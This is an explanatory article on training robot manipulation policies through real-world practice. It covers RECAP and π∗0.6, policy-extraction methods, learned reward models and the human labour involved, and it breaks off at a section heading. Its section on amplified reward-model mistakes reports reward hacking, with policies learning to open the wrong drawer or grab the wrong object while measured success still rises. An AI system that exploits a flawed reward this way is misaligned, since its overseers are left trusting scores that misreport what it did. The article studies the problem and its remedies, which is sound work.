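Suppose the robot drags the hem of a shirt into place in 70 out of 100 attempts and flicks it in the other 30. If 20% of the drags and 80% of the flicks earn a positive label, 14 drags and 24 flicks are positive. A policy trained on these attempts and given the positive label as input will therefore flick 63% of the time (24 out of 38), without any additional demonstrations of flicking.

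A technique called classifier-free guidance can strengthen the label's effect. At each small step from noise to action, the network predicts one direction with the label and one without, and the program adds *β* times the difference to the unlabelled direction. *DistAL* (2026) also uses this technique to steer a VLA towards high-advantage actions. In the hem example, *β* = 2 would raise the share of flicks to about 87%. Amin and colleagues normally leave *β* at 1 and sometimes use moderate values between 1.5 and 2.5. They found that high values push the robot towards the extremes of what it has learned and can make its movements too aggressive.

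If the advantages are exact and the network fits the data perfectly, the new policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the behaviour that produced the data. But that behaviour is a mix of human operators and every earlier policy, so in principle the new policy could be better than the mix and still worse than the previous policy. Bayes' rule also can't raise an action's probability from zero, so a robot that never flicks the hem has no flicks to reinforce. RECAP does little to find new actions. It relies on the policy's randomness and on human interventions, an approach that Amin and colleagues themselves call naive.

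After each batch of practice, Amin and colleagues retrain both networks from the pretrained versions, because building on the previous round's networks risks gradual drift. They report that a round took about 200 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, and ranged from 20 to 520 hours. Running the improved policy takes no more computation than running the original, since the robot doesn't need the value function while it works.

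### Other ways to extract a policy

RECAP's labels are only one form of policy extraction. According to *OGPO* (2026), once there is a critic, the only remaining step is to make high-advantage actions more likely and low-advantage actions less likely. The main methods for doing this differ in how they treat bad actions and in what they need from the network.

Filtering is the simplest method. A team can keep only successful attempts, or it can select parts of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) describes a version that trains only on actions with a positive estimated advantage, and *ALIGN* (2026) cites a system called GR-RL that keeps the stretches in which the robot made progress. Filtering works with any network that can learn by imitation, but it loses the information in the discarded data.

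Copying successes can also make a policy worse. In the 96-robot study, the policy for packing a phone and its accessories into a box started at 79.2% success. With 16 robots practising, training evenly on their successful attempts lowered that to 64.2%. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only one small step on fresh attempts, because the experiment took many steps on a store of older ones. The store also contained none of the original demonstrations, so the policy may have narrowed around a limited set of its own successes.

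*Learning from Fleet Experience* addressed the problem by using failures to choose which successes to train on more often. For each failure, the program takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end, searches the successful attempts for similar moments, and trains the policy more often on what the robot did then. If the lid of the phone box topples, the policy gets extra training on attempts in which the lid went on. With the same 16 robots, the policy reached 86.7%, and with 96 robots it reached 98.3%. The method needs no value function, but it needs enough successful attempts to include a moment similar to the failure. With only eight robots, the policy fell to 70.8%, below its level before practice.

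Advantage-weighted regression trains on all the data but gives some actions more weight than others. Each action's weight is exp(*A*/*β*), where *β* is now a temperature that controls how sharply the weights differ. With *β* = 0.05, the clean sleeve fold from the earlier example gets a weight of about 2.7 and the fumble about 0.25, so training counts the clean fold eleven times as much. The weights never go below zero. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) points out that a bad action therefore gets less emphasis, but nothing pushes the policy away from it. Amin and colleagues object that the method amounts to filtered imitation, because much of the data gets hardly any weight.

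Researchers disagree about whether weighted regression suits flow-matching models. The original method weights the log-probability of each action, which these models don't readily provide, so *Learning While Deploying* (2026) calls it a poor match for them. *VLAW* (2026) weights the flow-matching error instead. This is an approximation, but RECAP relies on a similar one.

Policy gradients do push away from bad actions. The best-known version, proximal policy optimization (PPO), multiplies each action's advantage by the ratio

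π_new(*a*|*o*) / π_old(*a*|*o*)

and limits how far the ratio can move from 1 in a single update. A positive advantage raises the probability of the action and a negative one lowers it. The difficulty is in computing the ratio. A chunk of 50 commands for two arms with seven motors each, counting the grippers, is a list of 700 numbers. To find the probability of one particular list, a program would have to track how every step from noise to movement squeezes or stretches the space of possible chunks. Flow Policy Optimization, a recent variant, avoids this by building its updates from the flow-matching error.

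Old data are a second obstacle, because PPO works best when the actions come from a policy very close to the current one. A team using a simulator can collect fresh attempts after every few updates, but a team training four physical robots to handle laundry can't.

Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and choose among its suggestions. The policy generates, say, eight chunks, a critic scores each, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. If the policy flicks the hem 30% of the time, eight samples will include at least one flick about 94% of the time. *Q-VGM* (2026) notes that such methods don't alter the policy's parameters, so an unhelpful critic can't make the policy itself worse. However, the robot has to do extra computation for every decision, and picking the highest of eight scores favours actions the critic overrates. RECAP's value function could not be used this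 way because it scores situations the robot has reached, not actions it might take.

A critic can also improve the policy directly, because it can be used to find which small change to an action would raise its score, and training can then shift the policy toward that change. Passing this signal back through all the steps of a flow-matching model is hard with large VLAs, so *Learning While Deploying* uses a method that splits the signal into a separate target for each step. Other groups freeze the VLA and train a small network to adjust its movements, which takes much less computation but limits how far the behaviour can change.

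### What π∗0.6 practised

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a stationary robot with two arms, simple grippers and three cameras. They used the following tasks.

| Task | What counts as success | Time limit | Practice data |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Take one item from a basket, fold it and stack it | 200 s | 300 autonomous attempts per round |
| Diverse laundry | Fold a button-up shirt and stack it | 500 s | 450 autonomous attempts, 287 with corrections |
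| Double espresso | Grind, tamp, brew and serve without a serious mistake | 200 s | 414 autonomous attempts, 429 with corrections |
| Box assembly | Fold a box, label it and place it in a crate | 600 s | 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections per round |
| Collar test | Fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up | 200 s | 600 attempts per round |

The diverse-laundry policy practised on eleven kinds of clothing, from socks to jeans, but the team measured its performance only on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Human raters judged each attempt on several quality criteria, and the team combined these ratings into a single result, success or failure.

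Practice more than doubled π∗0.6's throughput on diverse laundry and espresso and cut its failure rate roughly in half, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before practice. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. That is a large improvement, but a 90% success rate still means one failure in every ten attempts.

The size of the espresso gain is uncertain. In their announcement, Amin and colleagues write that the success rate itself more than doubled. If so, the rate started below 50%, and failures fell at least fivefold, much more than the factor of two in the paper.

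The T-shirts and shorts task was the easiest, and the policy already succeeded nearly as often as it could after training on demonstrations. After one round of practice its success rate was above 90%, and over two rounds its throughput rose by 50%. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. With the final policy, folding the box and labelling it each succeeded about 90% of the time. Most of the remaining failures came from running out of time.

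In the collar test, the team laid the shirt in a position that often made the policy trained on demonstrations fold it wrongly. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time and worked quickly. This shows that practice can remove a specific fault, though the test used only one shirt and a fixed starting position.

Amin and colleagues also ran the robot for long stretches. It made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes in a chocolate-packing factory, including 59 boxes in one recording. These runs are better evidence of endurance than of accuracy. The laundry run also tested the robot somewhere it had not practised, whereas the success rates were measured in the same settings as its practice.

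To compare methods of policy extraction, the team also trained policies on the T-shirts-and-shorts data with advantage-weighted regression and with a version of PPO. Both methods reached reasonable results but had trouble improving on the policy trained with demonstrations. The policy trained with weighted regression had a decent success rate but folded slowly. PPO was unstable unless the team kept each update very small, and with such small updates the policy learned little.

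All three methods used the same rollouts, so RECAP didn't do better because it had more data. But the comparison is weaker because the other two methods started from π0.6, an otherwise similar model that had not trained with advantage labels, so the test compares RECAP's whole recipe with theirs. It is also weaker because PPO had to learn from old data, the condition it handles worst. The result is a good reason to prefer RECAP when robot time is scarce, but it doesn't show which method would do best with a steady supply of fresh attempts.

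### Practice, corrections or simply more data?

These results all support the reliability claim, since practice on a task made the robot better at that task. Each policy was a specialist, and Physical Intelligence only later reused the specialists' rollouts to train a general model, π0.7. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own attempts and how much from human corrections.

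Folding T-shirts and shorts gives the clearest evidence of what a robot can learn from its own attempts, because the two rounds of practice included no human corrections. The 50% gain in throughput therefore came from 600 autonomous attempts and the verdicts on them. Corrections were left out because operators found it hard to correct the policy as its speed came close to the expert operator's. Practice narrowed the gap with the human on this task, but Amin and colleagues don't claim that the robot overtook its demonstrator.

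The gains on espresso, diverse laundry and box assembly come from a mix of attempts with corrections and attempts without them. Espresso had slightly more attempts with corrections than without. For box assembly, the main text describes the 600 uncorrected trials per round as autonomous, but the appendix calls them demonstrations.

The collar test has a similar problem. The main text describes it as learning purely from reinforcement, with no interventions or extra demonstrations, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections. If the appendix is right, the 97% result shows that the full method, including corrections, can remove a fault, but not that a robot can do so from its own practice alone.

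When Amin and colleagues presented the work at the RSS robotics conference in July 2026, they added a test of whether the autonomous attempts helped. They trained a version of the T-shirts-and-shorts policy without those attempts, and it did worse than the full version, which shows that the autonomous data contributed something. However, a strict test would have replaced those data with extra demonstrations, and this one only removed them. Amin and colleagues also report that the relative usefulness of practice and corrections varied by task, and that using both generally worked best.

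*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, comes closer to that control. On a set of grocery-restocking tasks, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised a policy's success rate only from about 57% to 61%, while three hours of practice with live human corrections raised it to 80%. Per hour, data from the robot's own mistakes improved the policy far more than ordinary demonstrations did. But the practice used HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail. Like DAgger, it uses no reward, so the result doesn't support reinforcement learning in particular.

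*SOP* also compares the two approaches directly. Ten robots practised restocking, laundry folding and box assembly for three hours while a shared model learned continuously. The model reached success rates of 94%, 96% and 98% on the three kinds of task with HG-DAgger. It did less well with RECAP, and the gap was widest in restocking, where the robots handled hundreds of different objects. *SOP* suggests this is because a value function has trouble scoring so many situations accurately, while a person who sees a robot reaching for the wrong carton can correct it.

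These outside tests don't reproduce RECAP exactly. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction for its comparison because, according to the paper, the official code and trained models weren't available when its experiments were submitted. The version in *SOP* learned continuously and handled several tasks at once, unlike the original. The 96-robot study also built its own version, with a single round of practice and no advantage labels in pretraining. It raised average success across five tasks from 81.0% to 85.8%, with success rising on three tasks and falling on two. I would not read much into the declines, since the original method gains from repeated rounds, and box assembly also got slower after its first round.

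The strongest evidence for practice without corrections comes from the failure-guided method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. People had supplied both demonstrations and corrections to build the starting policies, but during the final stage they only judged attempts, reset the scene and watched for safety. Average success on the five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, with each policy tested in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. However, the failure-guided method had far more experience to learn from than the RECAP version in the same study. For phone packing, the RECAP version had 458 new attempts, while the failure-guided method's 96 robots recorded 9,834 in a single day.

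The same study measured how often people succeeded at the tasks by teleoperation. Six operators averaged 80.7%, compared with 97.3% for the robots, and on phone packing they averaged 75%, compared with 98.3%. But the operators varied widely. On phone packing, one succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two in 19 of 20, and on every task the best operator succeeded at least 95% of the time. After practice, the robots did much better than the average operator and about as well as the best one, on tasks with a fixed set-up and a prescribed order of steps.

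## Who or what tells the robot whether it succeeded?

People had to score most of the practice described so far. At ten seconds per attempt, one person would have needed about 27 hours to judge the phone packing that 96 robots did in a single day. A reward model, which learns to score success or progress from camera images and an instruction, could take over this work. Since 2025, researchers have used several reward models to train real robots, with large gains, but the models also make mistakes that practice can amplify.

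### Why success is hard to measure

In a simulator, a program can check whether the robot succeeded. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, simulates a robot that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. An attempt succeeds if that drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. The simulator stores the position of every drawer, so a program can check this directly.

A real drawer has no such record. An engineer could fit it with a sensor, but each new drawer would need its own, and no sensor measures whether a shirt is well folded. Cameras help only partly. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact uncertain. A closed gripper doesn't confirm that the robot is holding the cup, and a robot that has made all the right washing motions may still leave the cup dirty.

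Written rules have a different weakness, because a robot can satisfy them without doing the task. A program could check that a folded shirt fits inside a rectangle of 25 by 35 centimetres, but a tightly crumpled shirt would pass too. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. It found that the easier verdicts are to obtain, and the earlier and more often they come, the weaker a high score is as evidence that the robot did the task.

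### A person judges each attempt

The most direct method is to have a person judge whether each attempt succeeded, as was done for π∗0.6. This needs no training data and works for any task a person can understand. People can also compare two attempts, or draw a curve over the recording to show how far the robot had got with the task at each moment. Researchers can later train a reward model on either kind of judgment.

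Human verdicts are the closest thing to a true score, but they contain errors. Wan and colleagues observe that studies often report how well a reward model agrees with people but much less often report how reliable those people were. The bigger problem is the amount of video people would have to watch. One training run in *CriticHack* uses 5,040 attempts, which would be 42 hours of video if each lasts half a minute, and trying three settings would triple that.

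### A classifier for one task

A team can label a few hundred final images of one task and train a network to classify the task as finished or unfinished. AutoEval, a system for testing robots, does roughly this. It runs a policy for a fixed time, then uses a trained classifier to label the final scene as a success or a failure. Wan and colleagues list it as having run unattended for 24 hours.

Such a classifier can work well on the task it was trained for. When Luo and colleagues trained one on the simulator's own outcome labels for the drawer task and used it as the reward, the policy succeeded more often without opening the wrong drawer more often. However, somebody has to collect and label new examples for every new task, which would be a lot of work for a general robot with a thousand tasks. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai,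 Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that even frameworks advertised as reusable often need new labelled examples for each task.

### One reward model for many tasks

A general vision-language model can already describe a picture of a drawer, so it may also be able to detect whether the drawer is open. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 existing models as judges of success on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model received the video and the instruction, then scored the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

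The mistakes were often simple. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained partly on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to a recording in which a gripper slumped beside the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut. It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave full marks for putting a toy monkey on a towel when the monkey was being held in the air above it. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe these videos, its descriptions identified the objects correctly but included a grasp and a placement that the videos did not clearly show.

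Lee and colleagues then trained their own reward model, also called RoboReward, on about 45,000 scored examples. Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so the team had to create examples of failure. For some, they kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for "put the pepper in the pot", a partial success for "put the pepper on the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot". For others, they cut a successful video short. Other AI models wrote and checked these labels, and a person checked every example in the test set.

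The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward missed the true score by 0.67 points on average, against 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The lead over GPT-5 mini is tiny, and newer general models have come out since. RoboReward's error also varied widely, with 0.10 points on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling towels. The test tasks were new to the model, but its training data included all of the robots.

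General models' scores also depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instruction for each of 2,390 of these recordings in about nine ways. The same video scored 1 with "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 with "After picking radish, place in pink bowl." When the rewording turned an action into a goal or the reverse, three of the general models rated the same recording a failure under one wording and a success under another for more than half of the recordings. RoboReward did so for about one in nine. The recordings came from RoboReward's own test set, which may give it an advantage, but the gap is too wide for that to be the whole explanation.

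### Progress and time to completion

A single score at the end of an attempt doesn't show which actions helped or hurt, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Progress models instead score every moment of the attempt. Most of their training labels are calculated from elapsed time, so people don't have to label each frame. If a person took 100 frames to put a cup on a shelf, frame 50 is labeled as half done.

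This idea had several early versions. Generative Value Learning (2024) asked a general model to estimate what percentage of the task was complete in each frame of a video, with the frames shuffled so that the model couldn't just count upwards. ReWiND (2025) trained a small network to estimate progress, and imitated failure by playing parts of videos backwards, so that a cup placed on a shelf comes off it again. SARM (2025) divides long tasks into stages, so it needs people or software to label where each stage begins.

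VLAC, a model by Zhai and colleagues, takes two images and the instruction, and outputs how much further along the task is in the second image than in the first. The number is negative if the robot has gone backwards. The model was trained on more than 4,000 hours of successful recordings, about three-quarters of which show people. If the first image is frame 20 of 100 and the second is frame 60, the training label is 50%, because 40 of the remaining 80 frames have passed. In 5% of the samples, the instruction comes from a different video and the label is zero. A separate output indicates whether the task is done. For this output, frames from the first 80% of a recording are labeled unfinished and those from the last 5% finished. The frames in between get no label, because recordings rarely show exactly when the task ended.

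According to Wan and colleagues, Ghasemipour and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how many steps remain, a measure closely related to progress. A fall in the prediction serves as reward, and a prediction near zero indicates success. RECAP's value function makes a similar prediction but also learns from failures, which people have to label.

Elapsed time is not a useful measure of progress when a robot fails. A robot that nearly shelves the cup, drops it and starts again has used more time without getting closer to finishing. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding comparisons between videos. Its model, also called Robometer, trains on a million recordings that cover 21 kinds of robot and include human videos. It learns to estimate progress from the successful recordings. It also learns to judge which of two videos shows the task done better, for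 instance a success or a failure, or a forward video or a rewound one. Failed attempts only have to be labelled as failures, not scored for how far they got, and for much of the data it was already known which attempts had failed. For each frame, Robometer outputs a progress estimate and a probability of success.

The comparisons made a large difference on unfamiliar robots. Liang and colleagues collected 976 new recordings of six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from the training data. They checked whether each reward model ranked successful, mediocre and failed attempts at the same task in the right order. They scored this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean 82% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. The two versions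 of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47, VLAC 0.08 and ReWiND 0.01, although Liang and colleagues had retrained ReWiND on Robometer's data.

A version of Robometer trained on progress alone scored only 0.31. Yet in successful videos, its estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with time, close to the full model's 0.94. Testing on successful videos therefore shows very little about whether a reward model can recognise the many failures a robot produces while practising.

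### What happened when real robots trained on these scores

Lee et al. and Liang et al. both used learned rewards to train real robot arms. In both studies, the algorithm left the original policy unchanged and learned which random noise to start it from, which steers the policy towards some of its possible actions. Every percentage in the table comes from 20 trials. The monkey and drawer tests used the larger RoboReward model, and the other two used the smaller one.

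| Task | Before practice | Human verdicts | Robometer | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 75% | not tested | 50% | 10% |
| Pull out a drawer | 10% | 90% | not tested | 80% | 45% |
| A task with one stage | 20% | not tested | 85% | 55% | not tested |
| A task with two stages | 20% | not tested | 70% | 20% | not tested |

These are impressive gains for rewards that nobody had tuned to the task. With Robometer, the one-stage task took at most 45 minutes of practice. The model also determined when an attempt was over, so a person only had to put the objects back. On the drawer task, human verdicts led to only two more successes than RoboReward in 20 trials, so their advantage there is uncertain. Gemini's scores failed much more clearly on the monkey task.

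VLAC also did well on its developers' own robots. Zhai and colleagues report that success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and up to 100% when people helped the robot explore. Yet VLAC's ranking score on Liang and colleagues' recordings was near zero. One plausible explanation is that a reward model can work well in surroundings like those it was trained on but be nearly useless elsewhere. If so, a team would have to test the model in its own building before relying on it.

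All of these policies started at 30% or below. A reward model that works for improving a policy from 20% to 85% may be inadequate for improving one from 95% to 99%.

### When failures become rare

Suppose robots make 10,000 attempts, and the detector judging them passes 95% of true successes and catches 90% of true failures. That is a good detector. Robometer, which had the best average in Liang and colleagues' failure-detection test on 100 recordings from unfamiliar scenes, scored 0.81 out of 1, lower than this detector would score on the same mix. On towel folding, Robometer scored 0.58.

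| True success rate | Attempts flagged as failures | Real failures among them | Share of flags that are right | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 4,500 | 95% | 500 |
| 95% | 925 | 450 | 49% | 50 |
| 99% | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |

Every row uses the same detector. As the policy improves, successes become so common that the 5% the detector wrongly flags outnumber the real failures it flags.

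The effect of these labeling errors depends on how the policy learns. A method that copies only the attempts labeled as successes is barely affected, since at a 95% success rate 9,025 of those 9,075 attempts really succeeded. The errors do more harm to a method that learns from failures, because half of the attempts labeled as failures actually succeeded. The failure-guided method from the 96-robot study, for example, would spend half its effort trying to fix attempts that had gone well.

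If the errors are random, they slow learning but don't reverse it. A true success scores 0.95 on average and a true failure 0.10, however often the policy succeeds, so good behaviour still scores higher on average. But telling a policy that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 95% of the time takes more than three times as many attempts with this detector as with perfect verdicts. Even a flawless policy would appear to succeed only 95% of the time.

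Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If the detector always marks shirts with one sleeve tucked underneath as failures, practice will discourage a good way of folding. If it always misses a certain failure, such as the monkey held above the towel, practice won't discourage it. As the policy gradually stops making the failures that the detector catches, the remaining failures are mostly ones that the detector misses.

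This problem can be partly avoided because failures tend to cluster. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures in just a quarter of the starting positions. If all starting positions are equally common, the policy fails about 53% of the time in that quarter and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. With the same invented detector, 95% of the flags in the difficult quarter would be right, compared with about one in seven elsewhere. Practising mainly from the difficult positions, which *Mulligan* proposes for other reasons, would therefore make the detector's flags more reliable, but it would not help with failures the detector always misses.

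### How practice amplifies a reward model's mistakes

During practice, training reinforces any attempt that scores well, including one scored well by mistake. A policy can therefore learn the wrong behaviour without any intention on the robot's part, which researchers call reward hacking. Liang and colleagues saw this on a real arm, where RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. Those attempts ended early as supposed successes, and training reinforced them, which helps explain why RoboReward reached 55% and Robometer reached 85%.

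Robometer has a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues used its success estimate to train a policy on the simulated drawer task. Over five training runs, the success rate rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the robot also opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one more often. That rate rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's true outcomes, success rose by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings barely changed. RoboReward produced the same pattern as Robometer.

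They then ran the trained policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row.

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After practice with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After practice with true outcomes | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference between the last two wrong-drawer rates has a large uncertainty, about ten percentage points either way, but the real arm showed the same effect as the simulation. A team that tracked only the success rate would have concluded that practice with Robometer was working.

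A standard accuracy test would also have hidden Robometer's difficulty with wrong-drawer openings. Given a random success and a random failure from the original policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But most of those failures are easy to recognise because the robot achieves very little. When the failure is a wrong-drawer opening, the figure drops to 54%, barely better than chance. Robometer detects that a drawer is opening but is poor at identifying which drawer the instruction means. Its built-in rule for ending an attempt as a success fired on 89% of wrong-drawer openings in one set of attempts and on only 73% of true successes.

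The effect follows from a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the original policy. In the ideal case, the new share of an outcome is

new share = old share × (average of e^(*r*/*β*) for that outcome) / (average of e^(*r*/*β*) for all attempts),

where *r* is the score and *β* sets how strongly training holds the policy back. This is the same kind of exponential weighting as in advantage-weighted regression. When *β* is large, so that training is gentle, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

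In the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. With an illustrative *β* of 0.5, and every attempt given its group's average score, the formula raises successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to 23%. The measured values after training were 27% and 25%. Both outcomes replaced some of the attempts in which the robot did nothing useful.

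Stronger training can lower the success rate. In a simpler set-up, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, one training method led it to settle on the highest-scoring sequences. Those mostly opened the wrong drawer, and the success rate dropped.

Luo and colleagues also used the formula to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. They predicted that Robometer would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two they disappeared. The reward model's effect depended on where the cubes stood, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge whether it is safe to train on.

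In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a more encouraging result, a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recordings and the success of policies trained on it. The two results can both be true, because accuracy is a reasonable guide to how much a policy will improve overall but doesn't reliably predict which mistakes will grow during training.

### Remedies

Manufactured failures are the most widely used remedy, and they help. Without them, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 points to 1.45. But the error hardly changed on the part of the test that used DROID arms, for which the training data already contained thousands of human-scored attempts, many of them real failures. Manufactured failures therefore seem most useful where real ones are missing.

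Examples of failure also protect only against the kinds of mistake they contain. Robometer's training includes videos paired with the wrong instruction, but a video of a robot wiping a table teaches it little about telling the upper drawer from the middle one. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object in the same scene. That is sensible advice for this mistake, but people have to notice each kind of mistake before they can add examples of it.

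Luo and colleagues also changed the reward itself. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer reward, and succeeded about as often. The method depends on a simulator that can undo part of an attempt. Withholding the reward whenever any other object moved was simpler but failed, because successful attempts often nudged the neighbouring drawers.

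Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on new attempts. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, which raised its ranking score on that kind of data from 0.44 to 0.80. A lighter form of fine-tuning that needs only one graphics processor did nearly as well, so a general reward model can adapt to local conditions with modest computing power.

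However, retraining the reward model once isn't enough. Like old rollouts, the correction becomes outdated, because practice moves the policy towards behaviour that the reward model still misjudges, as Wan and colleagues point out. Retraining has to continue as the policy changes, and each round needs new judgments of success from a more reliable source, usually people.

Wan and colleagues suggest a way to save some of that labour. A team would score the same attempts with several reward models that the policy never trained on, and look for attempts that only the reward model used in training counts as successes. This would catch errors peculiar to that model. But it would have missed the wrong-drawer error if RoboReward had been the only other model, because RoboReward gave wrong-drawer openings the same average score as successes, 0.95. Reward models that learn from similar data can easily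 make the same mistakes.

### The work that remains for people

The most practical safeguard so far is a small human audit before training. The team runs the original policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the reward model's average score for each group. If wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. Luo and colleagues tested this check on nine combinations of task, policy and reward, and it was right every time, although they made two of the predictions after training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. A person can label a few hundred attempts by hand, so the check also works without a simulator.

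Labelling at most a tenth of the attempts saves people a lot of work. Early in practice, when a policy usually fails, a learned reward can replace most of the human monitoring. People still have to decide what counts as success, put the objects back, and look for kinds of failure that nobody had thought to label. The audit can miss those failures too, because it tests only for the ones people chose to count.

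Learned reward therefore mostly moves the human bottleneck rather than removing it, and the remaining work gets harder as the robot improves. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time, a person could review the 925 attempts the hypothetical detector flagged, instead of all 10,000, and correct the 475 that were actually successes. The 50 failures the detector missed are harder to find because they are scattered among the 9,075 attempts that passed, about one in 180. If the robot succeeds 99% of the time, only about one in 940 passed attempts is a missed failure, so a person would have to watch about that many to find one.

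## How much robot time and human labour does real-world practice take?

Besides judging attempts, people have to put the objects back, free a jammed gripper, restart a frozen computer and stop the arm before it hits something. Practice scales only if useful data grow faster than this work does. Recent methods have cut robot time to a few hours per task, and sometimes to minutes, but most still have a person beside every robot.

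### A day of packing phones

The 96 robots that practised packing phones made 9,834 attempts in a day, or about 410 hours of robot work at two and a half minutes each. After each attempt, a person had to lay out the phone, charger and other contents again. If resetting took 30 seconds and judging the attempt took ten, people spent about 109 hours on both. Teleoperating the same number of attempts would have taken people about 492 hours, because someone would have had to steer each attempt as well as reset it.

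By this estimate, an hour of labour produced four and a half times as many attempts as it would have with teleoperation. That saves a lot of labour, but the ratio doesn't improve with a larger fleet, because twice as many attempts would still have needed twice as much resetting and judging.

The robots also started with a lot of human help. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies trained on demonstrations alone averaged a 36.3% success rate across five tasks. Live human corrections raised that to 81.0%, and the final stage raised it to 97.3%. Almost three-quarters of the improvement therefore came while people were still correcting the robots.

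Equipment faults were frequent but took up only 1.3% of total robot time. One occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once per robot every 35 hours. The software restarted only the affected robot while the others kept working. One robot, for instance, lost contact with a sensor in its base and was collecting data again 13 minutes later. If every fault had stopped all 96 robots for 13 minutes, the fleet would have lost more than a third of its day.

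Restarting fixes only software problems, though, so operators still had to repair hardware. A failed attempt can also break something or, as Gao and colleagues point out, leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. Teams reduce these risks by limiting how far a practising robot may stray from familiar movements, but this also limits what it can discover.

### From bins to sockets

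In an early project called QT-Opt, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) avoided most of the resetting by having Google's robot arms learn to pick objects out of bins. After each grasp, the arm could drop the object back into the bin, ready for the next attempt. The arms made about 580,000 grasps in about 800 robot-hours, or one every five seconds per arm. Few useful jobs can be reset this easily. Once a plug is in its socket, for example, someone or something has to pull it out before the robot can practise again.

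AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, sent robots around office buildings to try tasks that language models had suggested. Teleoperated attempts succeeded 82% of the time, and the learned policy's attempts less than 5% of the time. At those rates, the policy needs more than 16 times as many attempts as a person for each success. Attempts that take little human labour are therefore worth collecting only once the policy is reasonably good.

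HIL-SERL, also from 2024, made practice on precise tasks workable by having a person watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong. A small network starts from a few demonstrations and learns continuously during this practice. In the original tests, robots became highly reliable at jobs such as motherboard and furniture assembly within hours.

Two teams that reran HIL-SERL found that it needs a narrow range of starting positions or a lot of human help. In a simulated nut-fitting task, Ankile and colleagues saw its success rate fall from 94% to 2% when they widened the range of starting positions. In *Learning Where it Matters*, Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used it to press a LEGO brick into place and reached 92% success, but with 238 human takeovers in 356 attempts. Both teams were comparing it with their own methods, so these may not be its best results.

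### How much practice recent methods need

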